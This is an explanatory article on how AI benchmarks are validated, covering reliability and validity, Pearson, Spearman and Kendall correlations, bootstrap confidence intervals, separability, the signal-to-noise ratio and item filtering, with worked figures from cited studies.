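# How to check that an AI benchmark works: telling models apart, measuring the right concept, and agreeing with experts and users

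## What does it mean to validate a benchmark?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Each task, such as a question to answer or a bug to fix, is called an item. The scoring rule turns a model's response to each item into a number, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the average over the items is the model's score. Sorting the models by score gives a ranking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The model writes a short answer to each problem and gets a point if that answer exactly matches the correct one. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which is the benchmark's concept (psychologists say "construct").

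Nobody can measure a model's reasoning ability directly, so a benchmark has to serve as a proxy, and it may be a poor one. It may not even tell models apart. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark of 406 items on Indian financial regulation. All twelve models in the study got the same 143 items right, and none got another 5 right, so those 148 items, over a third of the benchmark, don't help distinguish these models.

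A benchmark can also separate models by something other than what it is meant to measure. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy is closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A company that picks the model with the best BBQ accuracy may therefore be picking the one that reasons best rather than the least biased one.

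### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a benchmark's scores, so the same scores can be valid for one purpose and doubtful for another. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

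*Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 questions. A modest inference is that the model would pass about the same share of further questions drawn in the same way. The claim that it "has strong reasoning ability" goes much further, because it also covers questions worded differently, other kinds of task and the conditions in which people will use the model. Testing the model on more questions makes the modest inference safer but doesn't support the broader claim.

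A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when someone repeats it. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) puts reliability and validity on one scale. Both require two measurements to agree, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Running GSM8K twice on the same model would test its reliability. Comparing the benchmark's ranking of models with the judgment of maths teachers who had watched the models work through fresh problems would be much closer to a test of validity. Testing the models on new questions by the same writers would fall in between, since Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree.

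Validity requires some reliability, because scores that vary at random can't measure anything well, but even very consistent scores can be nearly useless. In *What Platform Scores Miss*, a study of AI teaching agents in medical education, three LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers) each scored the same 167 dialogues four times. DeepSeek V4 was the most consistent, with a standard deviation between runs (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 0.06, compared with 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.8. But DeepSeek also distinguished least between the eight agents, scoring them all between 82 and 95 points, while Claude's scores ranged from 61 to 92. These figures don't show which judge was right about the teaching.

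Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that reliability is enough for a ranking, and that only claims about capability require validity. The evidence is suggestive. When Paul compared rankings across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the order of the models hardly changed. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the score dropped from 93.9% on the "Verified" version to 77.8% on the harder "Pro" version, but the ranking stayed the same. The argument is fair as long as people take away only the order. In practice, they read the top model as the best programmer or the best reasoner, which is a claim about capability, so the ranking needs validity as much as the score does.

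### The checks

Validating a benchmark means collecting evidence for the interpretation people want to give its scores. Developers do this by asking some or all of the following questions.

- Do the models' scores lie further apart than chance alone would put them?
- Do models that experts already believe to be stronger score higher than models they believe to be weaker (a known-groups check)?
- Do the scores agree more with other benchmarks of the same concept than with benchmarks of different concepts?
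- Does the ranking match the one that experts, or a comparable benchmark, would give?
- Does it match preference votes, in which people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt?
- Do the scores follow user-reported satisfaction, the ratings that users give in surveys to their experience with a model?

To answer the last three questions, developers compare the benchmark with an outside measure, which psychologists call a criterion. An answer may stop being true once the benchmark becomes popular, because model developers start to train with it in mind.

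A benchmark can pass one validity test and fail another. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzes frontier models' scores on twelve benchmarks from one leaderboard. Some are "economic" benchmarks, meant to stand in for paid professional work. One test asked whether the economic benchmarks have something in common beyond what all twelve share. Another asked whether several separate abilities predict a model's economic scores better than one general index does. The two tests gave opposite results for the same benchmarks. The paper advises anyone who calls a benchmark valid to name the test behind the claim, which seems right.

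### Three correlations

Most of these checks produce a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of measurements agree. A correlation of 1 means they agree perfectly, 0 means they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Papers on benchmarks commonly use three types of correlation.

Pearson's correlation, $r$, works on the scores themselves. Suppose that model $i$ scores $x_i$ on the benchmark and gets a rating of $y_i$ from people, and that the averages over all models are $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. Then

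$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator grows when models above average on one measure are also above average on the other. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Pearson's $r$ reaches 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Spearman's correlation, $\rho$ (rho), ignores the size of the gaps between models. It replaces each score with its rank (1 for the best model, 2 for the next) and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. If there are no ties, this reduces to

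$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks.

Kendall's correlation, $\tau$ (tau), works on pairs of models. For each pair, check whether the two rankings put the same model ahead. If they agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a benchmark ranks five models A B C D E, and people rank them A B D C E. C and D each have a rank difference of 1, and the other three have 0. The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(5 \times 24) = 0.9$. Five models make ten pairs, and the rankings agree on the order of all but one, C and D, so Kendall's $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$.

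Both numbers describe the same two lists, so a rho of 0.9 in one paper does not show that a benchmark is better than one with a tau of 0.8 in another. Kendall's tau is easier to interpret, because the share of pairs on which the rankings agree is $(1+\tau)/2$, here 90%. With only five models, these are also the highest values possible short of perfect agreement. Swapping the top and bottom models instead of the two neighbours would lower rho to −0.6 and tau to −0.4.

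Pearson's correlation needs actual scores. Suppose the benchmark gives the five models 90, 80, 61, 60 and 40 points, and people rate them 9, 8, 6, 6.1 and 4 out of 10. C and D are still in opposite orders, but $r$ is 0.999 because the two models are nearly level on both measures. Both rank correlations ignore the size of the gap, so they fall by the same amount when two neighbouring models swap places, whether the models are nearly equal or thirty points apart. How much a high value proves with so few models is a separate problem.

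### Two meanings of "discriminant validity"

Before 1959, psychologists mostly validated a new test by showing that it agreed with an older test of the same trait or with a teacher's opinion. This is convergent validity, which means that a test correlates strongly with other measures of the same concept. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske added discriminant validity, which means that a test correlates less with measures of other concepts. They reasoned that anyone who proposes a new concept has in mind some difference from existing ones ("One cannot define without implying distinctions"), so that difference needs checking too.

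Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. The same three correlated at 0.29 to 0.48 with three subtests of mental alertness, which is roughly ordinary intelligence. The supposed measures of social intelligence therefore had more in common with a general ability test than with each other. They did measure something, but there was no sign in the data of a separate social intelligence.

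The same idea applies to AI benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates it with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate no better with FrontierMath scores than with scores on geography or history trivia, there is little reason to say that the two benchmarks measure mathematics rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) goes further and asks for reasoning scores to be uncorrelated with theoretically distinct abilities such as social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske require only that this correlation be lower than the one between measures of the same concept. Their requirement is more workable, since a model that is good at one thing is often good at others.

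In work on AI benchmarks, "discriminant validity" and similar phrases can also mean a benchmark's ability to tell models apart. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) defines a benchmark's validity by how well its items discriminate among frontier models. Under that definition, an item counts most when its difficulty is close to what the best current models can do. The definition doesn't depend on what the items are about, so a benchmark advertised as a test of ethics could be full of hard algebra and still count as highly valid.

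Other papers give the two properties different names. *Benchmark^2* (2026) calls the ability to tell models apart "discriminability", and *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) calls it "discriminative power" and tests it separately from convergent validity. "Discriminative power" is the better name for this ability. "Discriminant validity" can then keep its 1959 meaning, which is that a measure correlates less with measures of other concepts than with measures of the same one.

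The difference matters when two benchmarks disagree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on several benchmarks for judges. Their results spanned 13.5 percentage points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on the first and 19th on the second. Part of the explanation may be that MT-Bench has low discriminative power, since its results are so close together that a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The other part is that the benchmarks measure different concepts. MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether it can spot the objectively correct answer. Adding items to MT-Bench would help tell the judges apart, but it would still measure preference rather than correctness.

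High discriminative power is no evidence of discriminant validity either. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, built a fairness benchmark that tests whether a model distinguishes, for example, predicting who will get a job from deciding who should. Its main score separates 13 of the 15 pairs among six models, while BBQ accuracy separates 7, though some of that gap is due to the number of items in each benchmark. The count of separated pairs doesn't show whether the new score measures something that older fairness benchmarks miss. Testing that requires checking how the score correlates with theirs.

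### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

"Separates" in that last example has a technical sense, which depends on the confidence interval. A model's score would have been a little higher or lower if the benchmark had used other items of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for this. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the model that passes 430 of 500 questions, the score is 86% and the interval runs from about 83% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% could easily be no better.

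Simple scores have textbook formulas for the interval. For more complicated scores, researchers mostly use the bootstrap, which estimates the interval by resampling the items many times. They draw 500 items at random from the benchmark's 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They then compute the score on the drawn items. After repeating this a couple of thousand times, they discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The range of the remaining scores is the 95% interval.

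To compare two models, researchers repeatedly redraw the benchmark's items at random, score both models on the same redrawn set, and record the difference. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, they count the models as separated. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle both images and text, uses this method with 2,000 redraws of its 6,238 items for each of the 861 pairs among 42 models.

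The hard part is choosing what to redraw. Bhargava and colleagues ran each of their 697 scenarios three times per model, reduced the three runs to one majority verdict, and then redrew whole scenarios. Treating three answers to the same question as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow. Desai and colleagues wanted intervals for correlations between benchmarks, where each model is one data point, so they redrew models. They redrew whole families at a time because models from the same family tend to score alike.

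### How often benchmark authors check

The best count comes from Bean and colleagues, who reviewed benchmarks for large language models published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 papers, from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

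Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what it should. 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar concepts, and 32.4% with human performance. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined their concept, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

The 53.4% figure is less reliable than it looks. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper had assessed its benchmark's validity. There were three possible answers, so guessing would have produced agreement a third of the time. Corrected for that, agreement was 0.305 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was also poor on whether a paper compared its results with similar benchmarks (61%, or 0.22 after the correction). The criterion for assessing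 validity was also lenient, since a paper could pass by merely suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. So the figure probably shows only that about half the papers assessed validity, on a generous reading.

The selection also has gaps. In a trial on 50 papers, the screening model rejected one of the nine that belonged in the review, so the final set of 445 probably leaves out some relevant papers. The review also excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential. It stops in 2024, so it doesn't cover current practice. For instance, *PRISM-VLM* and Bhargava and colleagues both compute bootstrap intervals, though two papers are too few to show a trend.

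The 16% figure is probably more reliable, because a reader can usually see quickly whether a paper contains an error bar or a statistical test. It is also more worrying, because a confidence interval takes only an afternoon to compute, while researchers can argue for years about whether a benchmark captures "reasoning". Without a confidence interval, readers have to work out for themselves whether the gap between first and second place is larger than chance would produce.

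## Are the scores spread out by more than chance?

A benchmark can't help anyone choose between models if they all score 90% on it. The simplest measure of spread is the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation uses every score and is the square root of the scores' average squared distance from their mean.

The range and the standard deviation can both hide ties. Suppose ten models take two tests. On the first, nine models score 70% and the tenth scores 30%. On the second, the scores are evenly spaced from 30% to 70%. The range is 40 points on both tests, and the standard deviations are almost the same (12 and 13 points). Yet the first test separates only the weakest model from the rest, while the second puts every neighbouring pair more than 4 points apart.

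Scores often bunch together at one end of the scale. In a ceiling effect, the items are so easy that good models get nearly everything right and better models can't score much higher. In a floor effect, the items are so hard that weak and very weak models both fail nearly all of them. The floor can be well above 0%. In the benchmark on Indian financial regulation, one task asks whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer is "No" for 53 of the 62 pairs. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* points out that a program that always answered "No" would score 85.5%. The twelve models averaged 91.5%, only 6 points above that floor, and two of them scored below it.

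### How large is the noise?

Spread only means something in comparison with noise. The usual measure of noise is the standard error, which is the standard deviation a score would have if researchers kept drawing new sets of items of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

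For a model that scores 70% on 500 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/500}$, or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 66% to 74%. Another model with a similar score has an interval of about the same width, so the two intervals overlap unless the scores are about 8 points apart or more.

That test is stricter than necessary. Two independent errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions, so the standard error of the difference between the models is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, or 2.9 points here, rather than 4. A gap of 5.7 points is therefore enough for the interval around the difference to exclude zero.

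If both models answered the same items, an even smaller gap will do. A set that happens to contain many hard items pulls both scores down but has less effect on the difference between them. With $r$ as the correlation between the two models' results item by item, Miller's formula becomes

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

When $r$ is 0.5 and the two models have equal standard errors, the paired standard error equals that of one model, so a 4-point gap is enough. This case is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is close to that of a single model on most benchmarks.

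The paired test depends only on the items where the models differ. If model B alone gets $b$ items right and model A alone gets $c$ right, then

$$SE_{A-B} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose model A gets 350 of 500 items right and model B gets 370. If B alone is right on 62 items and A alone on 42, the standard error of the gap is 2.03 points, and the 4-point gap only just passes the test. If they differ on just 40 items, 30 in B's favour and 10 in A's, the standard error drops to 1.25 points and the same gap passes easily. Publishing only the two totals leaves out the counts needed to calculate this standard error.

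A benchmark that can just detect a 4-point gap will still miss a true gap of 4 points about half the time, because the measured gap will often come out a little smaller. To detect a true gap $\delta$ 80% of the time, the number of items has to be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference on one item. Miller sets $v$ at 1/9 and gets 969 items for a 3-point gap, hence the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. This is optimistic for most benchmarks, since the example assumes that a model's answers contain no randomness. With one answer per item, 70% accuracy and Wang's rule of thumb, $v$ is 0.21 and the benchmark needs about 1,800 items.

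The formula for the confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, the resulting intervals are usually much too narrow. At the extreme, a model that fails all 30 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, gets a standard error of zero, as if its score were certain. The Wilson interval, a better formula for small samples, runs from 0% to about 11%.

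### Random answers and related items

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over many answers per question removes most of the prediction noise but does not reduce the data noise.

HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to tell the models apart. Either pairing the models or averaging over many answers alone lowers this to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because prediction noise is usually the larger of the two sources of noise once the models are paired.

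Some developers run a benchmark several times and report how much the score varied. This measures only prediction noise, because every run uses the same questions. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model repeats its answers exactly on every run, we have no good reason to think the second is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the result.

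All these formulas also assume that the items are independent, and many aren't. GSM-Symbolic turns each school maths problem into a template and generates many variants of it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small maths model repeatedly on 100 of these problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals hardly changed in width, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

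The textbook correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ here is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, so ten variants per template should make the standard deviation $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74} = 2.8$ times as large. The measured ratio was 3.5. The formula underestimated it because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Each 100-template draw included a large share of the templates available, so results varied less between those draws than they would have with an unlimited supply.

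The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from only two projects instead of the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. But the effect can still change conclusions. The 406 items on Indian regulation come from 34 documents. Of the 66 pairs of models, 36 differed significantly when the bootstrap redrew single items, and 29 did when it redrew whole groups of documents.

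### Separability

Because the range and standard deviation can hide ties, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. The paper applies this measure to its own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model.

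The test covered 20 leading models from April 2024, which form 190 pairs. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs. MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark on which a judge marks each answer from 1 to 10, separated 22.6%. AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, separated 83.2%, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, separated 85.8%.

Part of Arena-Hard-Auto's lead over MT-Bench comes from its size. It collects 500 answers per model against MT-Bench's 160, which by itself makes the confidence intervals about 1.8 times narrower. For a comparison at equal size, Li and colleagues used their selection method to pick 250 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and drew another 250 at random. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs and the random ones 75.6%. Choosing good prompts therefore helps, but even the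 random prompts separated far more pairs than MT-Bench did. The number of prompts and the direct comparison with a baseline probably explain most of the difference between MT-Bench's 22.6% and Arena-Hard-Auto's 87.4%.

Requiring that intervals not overlap is, as shown above, stricter than testing the difference directly, which helps when there are many pairs to compare. If 20 models were equally good, a direct unpaired test at the 5% level would wrongly separate nine or ten of the 190 pairs, while the overlap rule would wrongly separate about one. But the overlap rule also misses many real differences that a paired test would find. Li and colleagues also used only 100 bootstrap rounds, so each end of an interval depends on the two or three most extreme draws.

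Separability depends on the models as much as on the benchmark. Few benchmarks will separate five versions of the same model, though any benchmark will separate a set ranging from tiny models to the best available. The 2024 percentages therefore can't be compared with figures for other sets of models. They are also a poor guide to how well these benchmarks separate the models of 2026, because scores tend to get closer together as models improve.

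### The signal-to-noise ratio

People who train models need a benchmark that can distinguish versions that differ only slightly. They often train a small model on each of several candidate datasets, see which model scores best, and use its dataset to train the large model. This works only if the small models' ranking holds at the larger scale.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, looked for a cheap way to predict when it will hold. Their signal is the range of the models' final scores divided by the mean score. Their noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by their mean. Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

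$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(\max_j m_j - \min_j m_j)\,/\,\bar{m}}{s_{\text{checkpoints}}\,/\,\bar{m}_{\text{checkpoints}}}$$

Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 42%, with a mean of 36%, and the last checkpoints of a typical model vary around 36% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The signal is 12/36, the noise is 1.5/36, and the ratio is 8. If the two means are about equal, they cancel out, so the ratio is roughly the gap between the best and worst models divided by the standard deviation of one model's random variation across checkpoints.

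To test the ratio, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different datasets. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of dataset pairs that ranked in the same order with small models (60 to 750 million parameters) as with billion-parameter models. The ratio predicted this share well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while signal or noise alone did not. Even the largest of these models is tiny by 2026 standards, so the result applies to early decisions about training and may not carry over to comparisons between finished frontier models.

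A larger benchmark isn't always better. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios raised the overall ratio, and the share of pairs on which the small models' ranking matched the large models' rose by 2.6 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues suspect that a low ratio indicates faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors are also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about 7 subjects would be in both groups by chance.

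A finer scoring rule can raise the ratio too. The small models solve almost none of the GSM8K maths problems, so their scores bunch near zero. The ratio was 1.2, which means that the distance from the best model to the worst was barely larger than one model's wobble. Heineman and colleagues then scored the models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer. The ratio rose to 7.0, and the share of pairs on which small and large models agreed rose from 46% to 77%. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. The new score measures something slightly different, though, because a model that assigns a high probability to the reference program may still be unable to write one that works.

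Checkpoint noise doesn't include data noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A benchmark of 30 problems could have a high ratio and still produce a different ranking with 30 new problems.

### Testing the Discriminability Score

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a single number for comparing the discriminative power of different benchmarks. They ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. The models have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They come from four families on paper, but nine of the eleven are versions of Qwen or built on it. Each benchmark gets three marks, which the paper combines into an overall quality score. One is for agreement with other benchmarks in the same field, one is for how rarely a larger model fails an item that a smaller one from its family gets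 right, and one is the Discriminability Score:

$$DS = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of pairs more than 2 points apart}}{m(m-1)/2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, $\bar{s}$ is their mean and $m$ is the number of models. The square root contains the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 points. If half the pairs do, the benchmark's score is multiplied by 0.71. Qian and colleagues consider a benchmark score above 0.4 good and one below 0.2 minimal.

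Dividing by the mean produces some odd results, because it gives higher values to benchmarks with low scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the models scored from 49% to 87%. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, they scored from 11% to 32%. The range on MATH-500 is almost twice as wide, but it gets 0.16 and IFBench gets 0.31.

Nothing in the formula justifies treating low scores as special or counting successes rather than errors. Going from 10% to 20% doubles a model's successes, while going from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth but halves its errors. Counting errors instead leaves the standard deviation and the gaps between models unchanged, but changes the mean from $\bar{s}$ to $1-\bar{s}$, which multiplies the formula's result by $\bar{s}/(1-\bar{s})$. The table shows roughly how the result changes if the mean lies in the middle of each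 range.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score (%) | Range (points) | Discriminability Score | Rough score when counting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 56–95 | 39 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500 | 49–87 | 38 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 37–85 | 48 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| IFBench | 11–32 | 21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 9–40 | 31 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| AIME 2024 | 0–53 | 53 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

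MATH-500 and IFBench swap places when scores are written as the percentage wrong instead of the percentage right, and this holds for any true means within their ranges. A measure of discriminative power shouldn't depend on whether someone writes "87% right" or "13% wrong". The signal-to-noise ratio mostly avoids this problem because it divides both the signal and the noise by a mean.

The 2-point threshold is also a problem. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and two models count as different if one solves a single extra problem. For models that solve about 30% of the problems, even a paired test would need a gap of around 16 points, or five problems, to tell them apart. On 500 items it would need about 4 points. A gap of 2 points exceeds the noise only on benchmarks with roughly 2,000 items or more. AIME's range of 16 problems is enough to tell the best of the 11 models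 from the worst, but its 0.74, by far the highest score in the table, is not evidence that it can distinguish models ranked next to each other.

### Items that separate no models

Researchers can also look for spread one question at a time. Educational testers have long judged a question by whether it separates strong students from weak ones. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI by treating models as students taking a quiz.

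The study of Indian regulation counts how many pairs of models each item separates. If $k$ of the 12 models get an item right, it separates $k(12-k)$ of the 66 pairs. That is 36 pairs when six models get it right, 11 when only one does, and none when all 12 are right or all 12 are wrong, as happens on 148 of the 406 items. A third of the items (134) account for 69% of the total across all items. The count ignores which models are right, so an item that only the six weakest models pass also gets the full 36.

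Deleting the items that don't separate any models widens the spread of scores, mostly because the same differences are divided by fewer items. On the regulation benchmark, the best model got 59 more items right than the worst, a gap of 14.5 percentage points on 406 items. Without the 148 uninformative items, the same 59-item difference would be a gap of 22.9 points on 258 items. The standard error would grow by nearly the same factor, so hardly any more pairs of models would become distinguishable. Deletion would still save the cost of running those items.

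Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) built *Prosa*, a benchmark made from 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, with 12,920 yes-or-no criteria for good answers. Three LLM judges used these criteria to score 16 models. The developers removed criteria that every model met or every model failed, criteria that the top two models failed and the bottom one met, and criteria on which a judge changed its verdict between runs. This left 8,408. The range of scores grew from 33.3 to 48.9 points and the average gap between neighbouring models from 2.22 to 3.26, which the paper presents as a 47% gain in discriminative power.

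The two figures measure the same thing, since the average gap between neighboring models in a ranking of 16 is always the range divided by 15. The gain also disappears when the points are converted back into criteria. The best model met about 4,300 more criteria than the worst before the filtering, and about 4,100 more afterwards. The gap widened in points only because there were fewer criteria in total.

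The three judges also agreed less often after the filtering, giving the same verdict in 83.8% of cases, down from 87.6%. This makes sense, because the criteria that every model meets are the easiest to agree on. But their rankings became more alike. They put 14 of the 16 models in the same place before the filtering and all 16 after it. The method itself may have produced some of this agreement, since the filters removed criteria that contradicted the existing order and the developers tested the result on the same 16 models. A stronger model might also meet, next year, a criterion that all 16 fail now.

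Choosing items that spread models' scores apart can make a ranking less dependable. When Qian and colleagues kept only the 35% of items that separated models best, the Discriminability Score rose from 0.34 to 0.48. But rankings from repeated random draws of items agreed less, with average Kendall's tau falling from 0.59 to 0.50. Tau rose to 0.69 when they also dropped items that smaller models tended to pass and larger ones to fail.

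### Spread that comes from something else

A benchmark needs spread to rank models, but that spread can come from the wrong trait, as with BBQ. Li and colleagues showed this on Arena-Hard-Auto by telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail. Its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, although its knowledge hadn't changed. After they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one (39.8 against 41.7). Separability was nearly the same without the adjustment (87.4%) as with it (86.8%), so it did not reveal the problem.

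The scoring rule can have the same effect. On the Indian regulation benchmark, the models' scores spanned 14.5 points when their answers were matched against a reference text. When an LLM judge decided whether the same answers were correct, the range was 7.6 points. When an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it, the range was 3.9 points. Judged by spread alone, text matching would be the best of the three.

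However, text matching and the judge ranked the models in unrelated orders (Spearman's rho was −0.27, which with twelve models is indistinguishable from zero). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under text matching, but the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers that text matching had marked down. The judge probably accepted too many. The author checked 14 of the 99 by hand, chosen because two judges disagreed about them, and rejected 7 of the 10 that this judge had accepted. Even so, some of the extra spread under text matching seems to reflect how closely a model's wording follows the reference. Close wording matters to a company whose software reads the answers, but much less to someone who wants to know which model understands the regulations.

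## Do stronger models do better on it than weaker ones?

A known-groups check tests a measure on groups that people already believe they can rank. Native speakers should do better than beginners on a new English test, and if they don't, its developers will first suspect the test. For an AI benchmark, the groups are models, so developers need a reason to call one model stronger than another before they look at the benchmark scores.

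The usual reason to expect one model to be stronger than another is size. Companies release many models in several sizes, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and the larger ones are generally more capable. Size is a poor guide when the models come from different families. In Qian and colleagues' tables for their 15 benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scores 84.6% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-72B, with nine times the parameters, scores 83.4%. Another reason to expect a model to be stronger is that it is newer, but newer versions don't always beat older ones. Qwen3-8B scores 9 points higher than the older Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 but 3 points lower on SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations.

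A third way to order models by expected strength is to use checkpoints from one training run, since a model should improve as it trains. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) analyzes benchmark items this way. These checkpoints differ in little except the amount of training, which makes the order cleaner, but usually only the developer has them.

Benchmarks pass this check very easily if developers look only at total scores. Qian and colleagues' models form ten pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, which gives 150 comparisons across the 15 benchmarks. The larger model scores higher in 149 comparisons and ties in one. It is always at least four times the size of the smaller model, so only a very bad benchmark would fail. Passing also doesn't show that a benchmark measures the concept it is meant to measure, because larger models are better at most things.

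### Counting inversions

Qian and colleagues therefore check the order item by item. They count an inversion whenever the larger model of a pair fails an item that the smaller one passes. Dividing the inversions by all comparisons gives a rate, which they turn into a score called Capability Alignment Deviation:

$$CAD = e^{-12 \times \text{inversion rate}}$$

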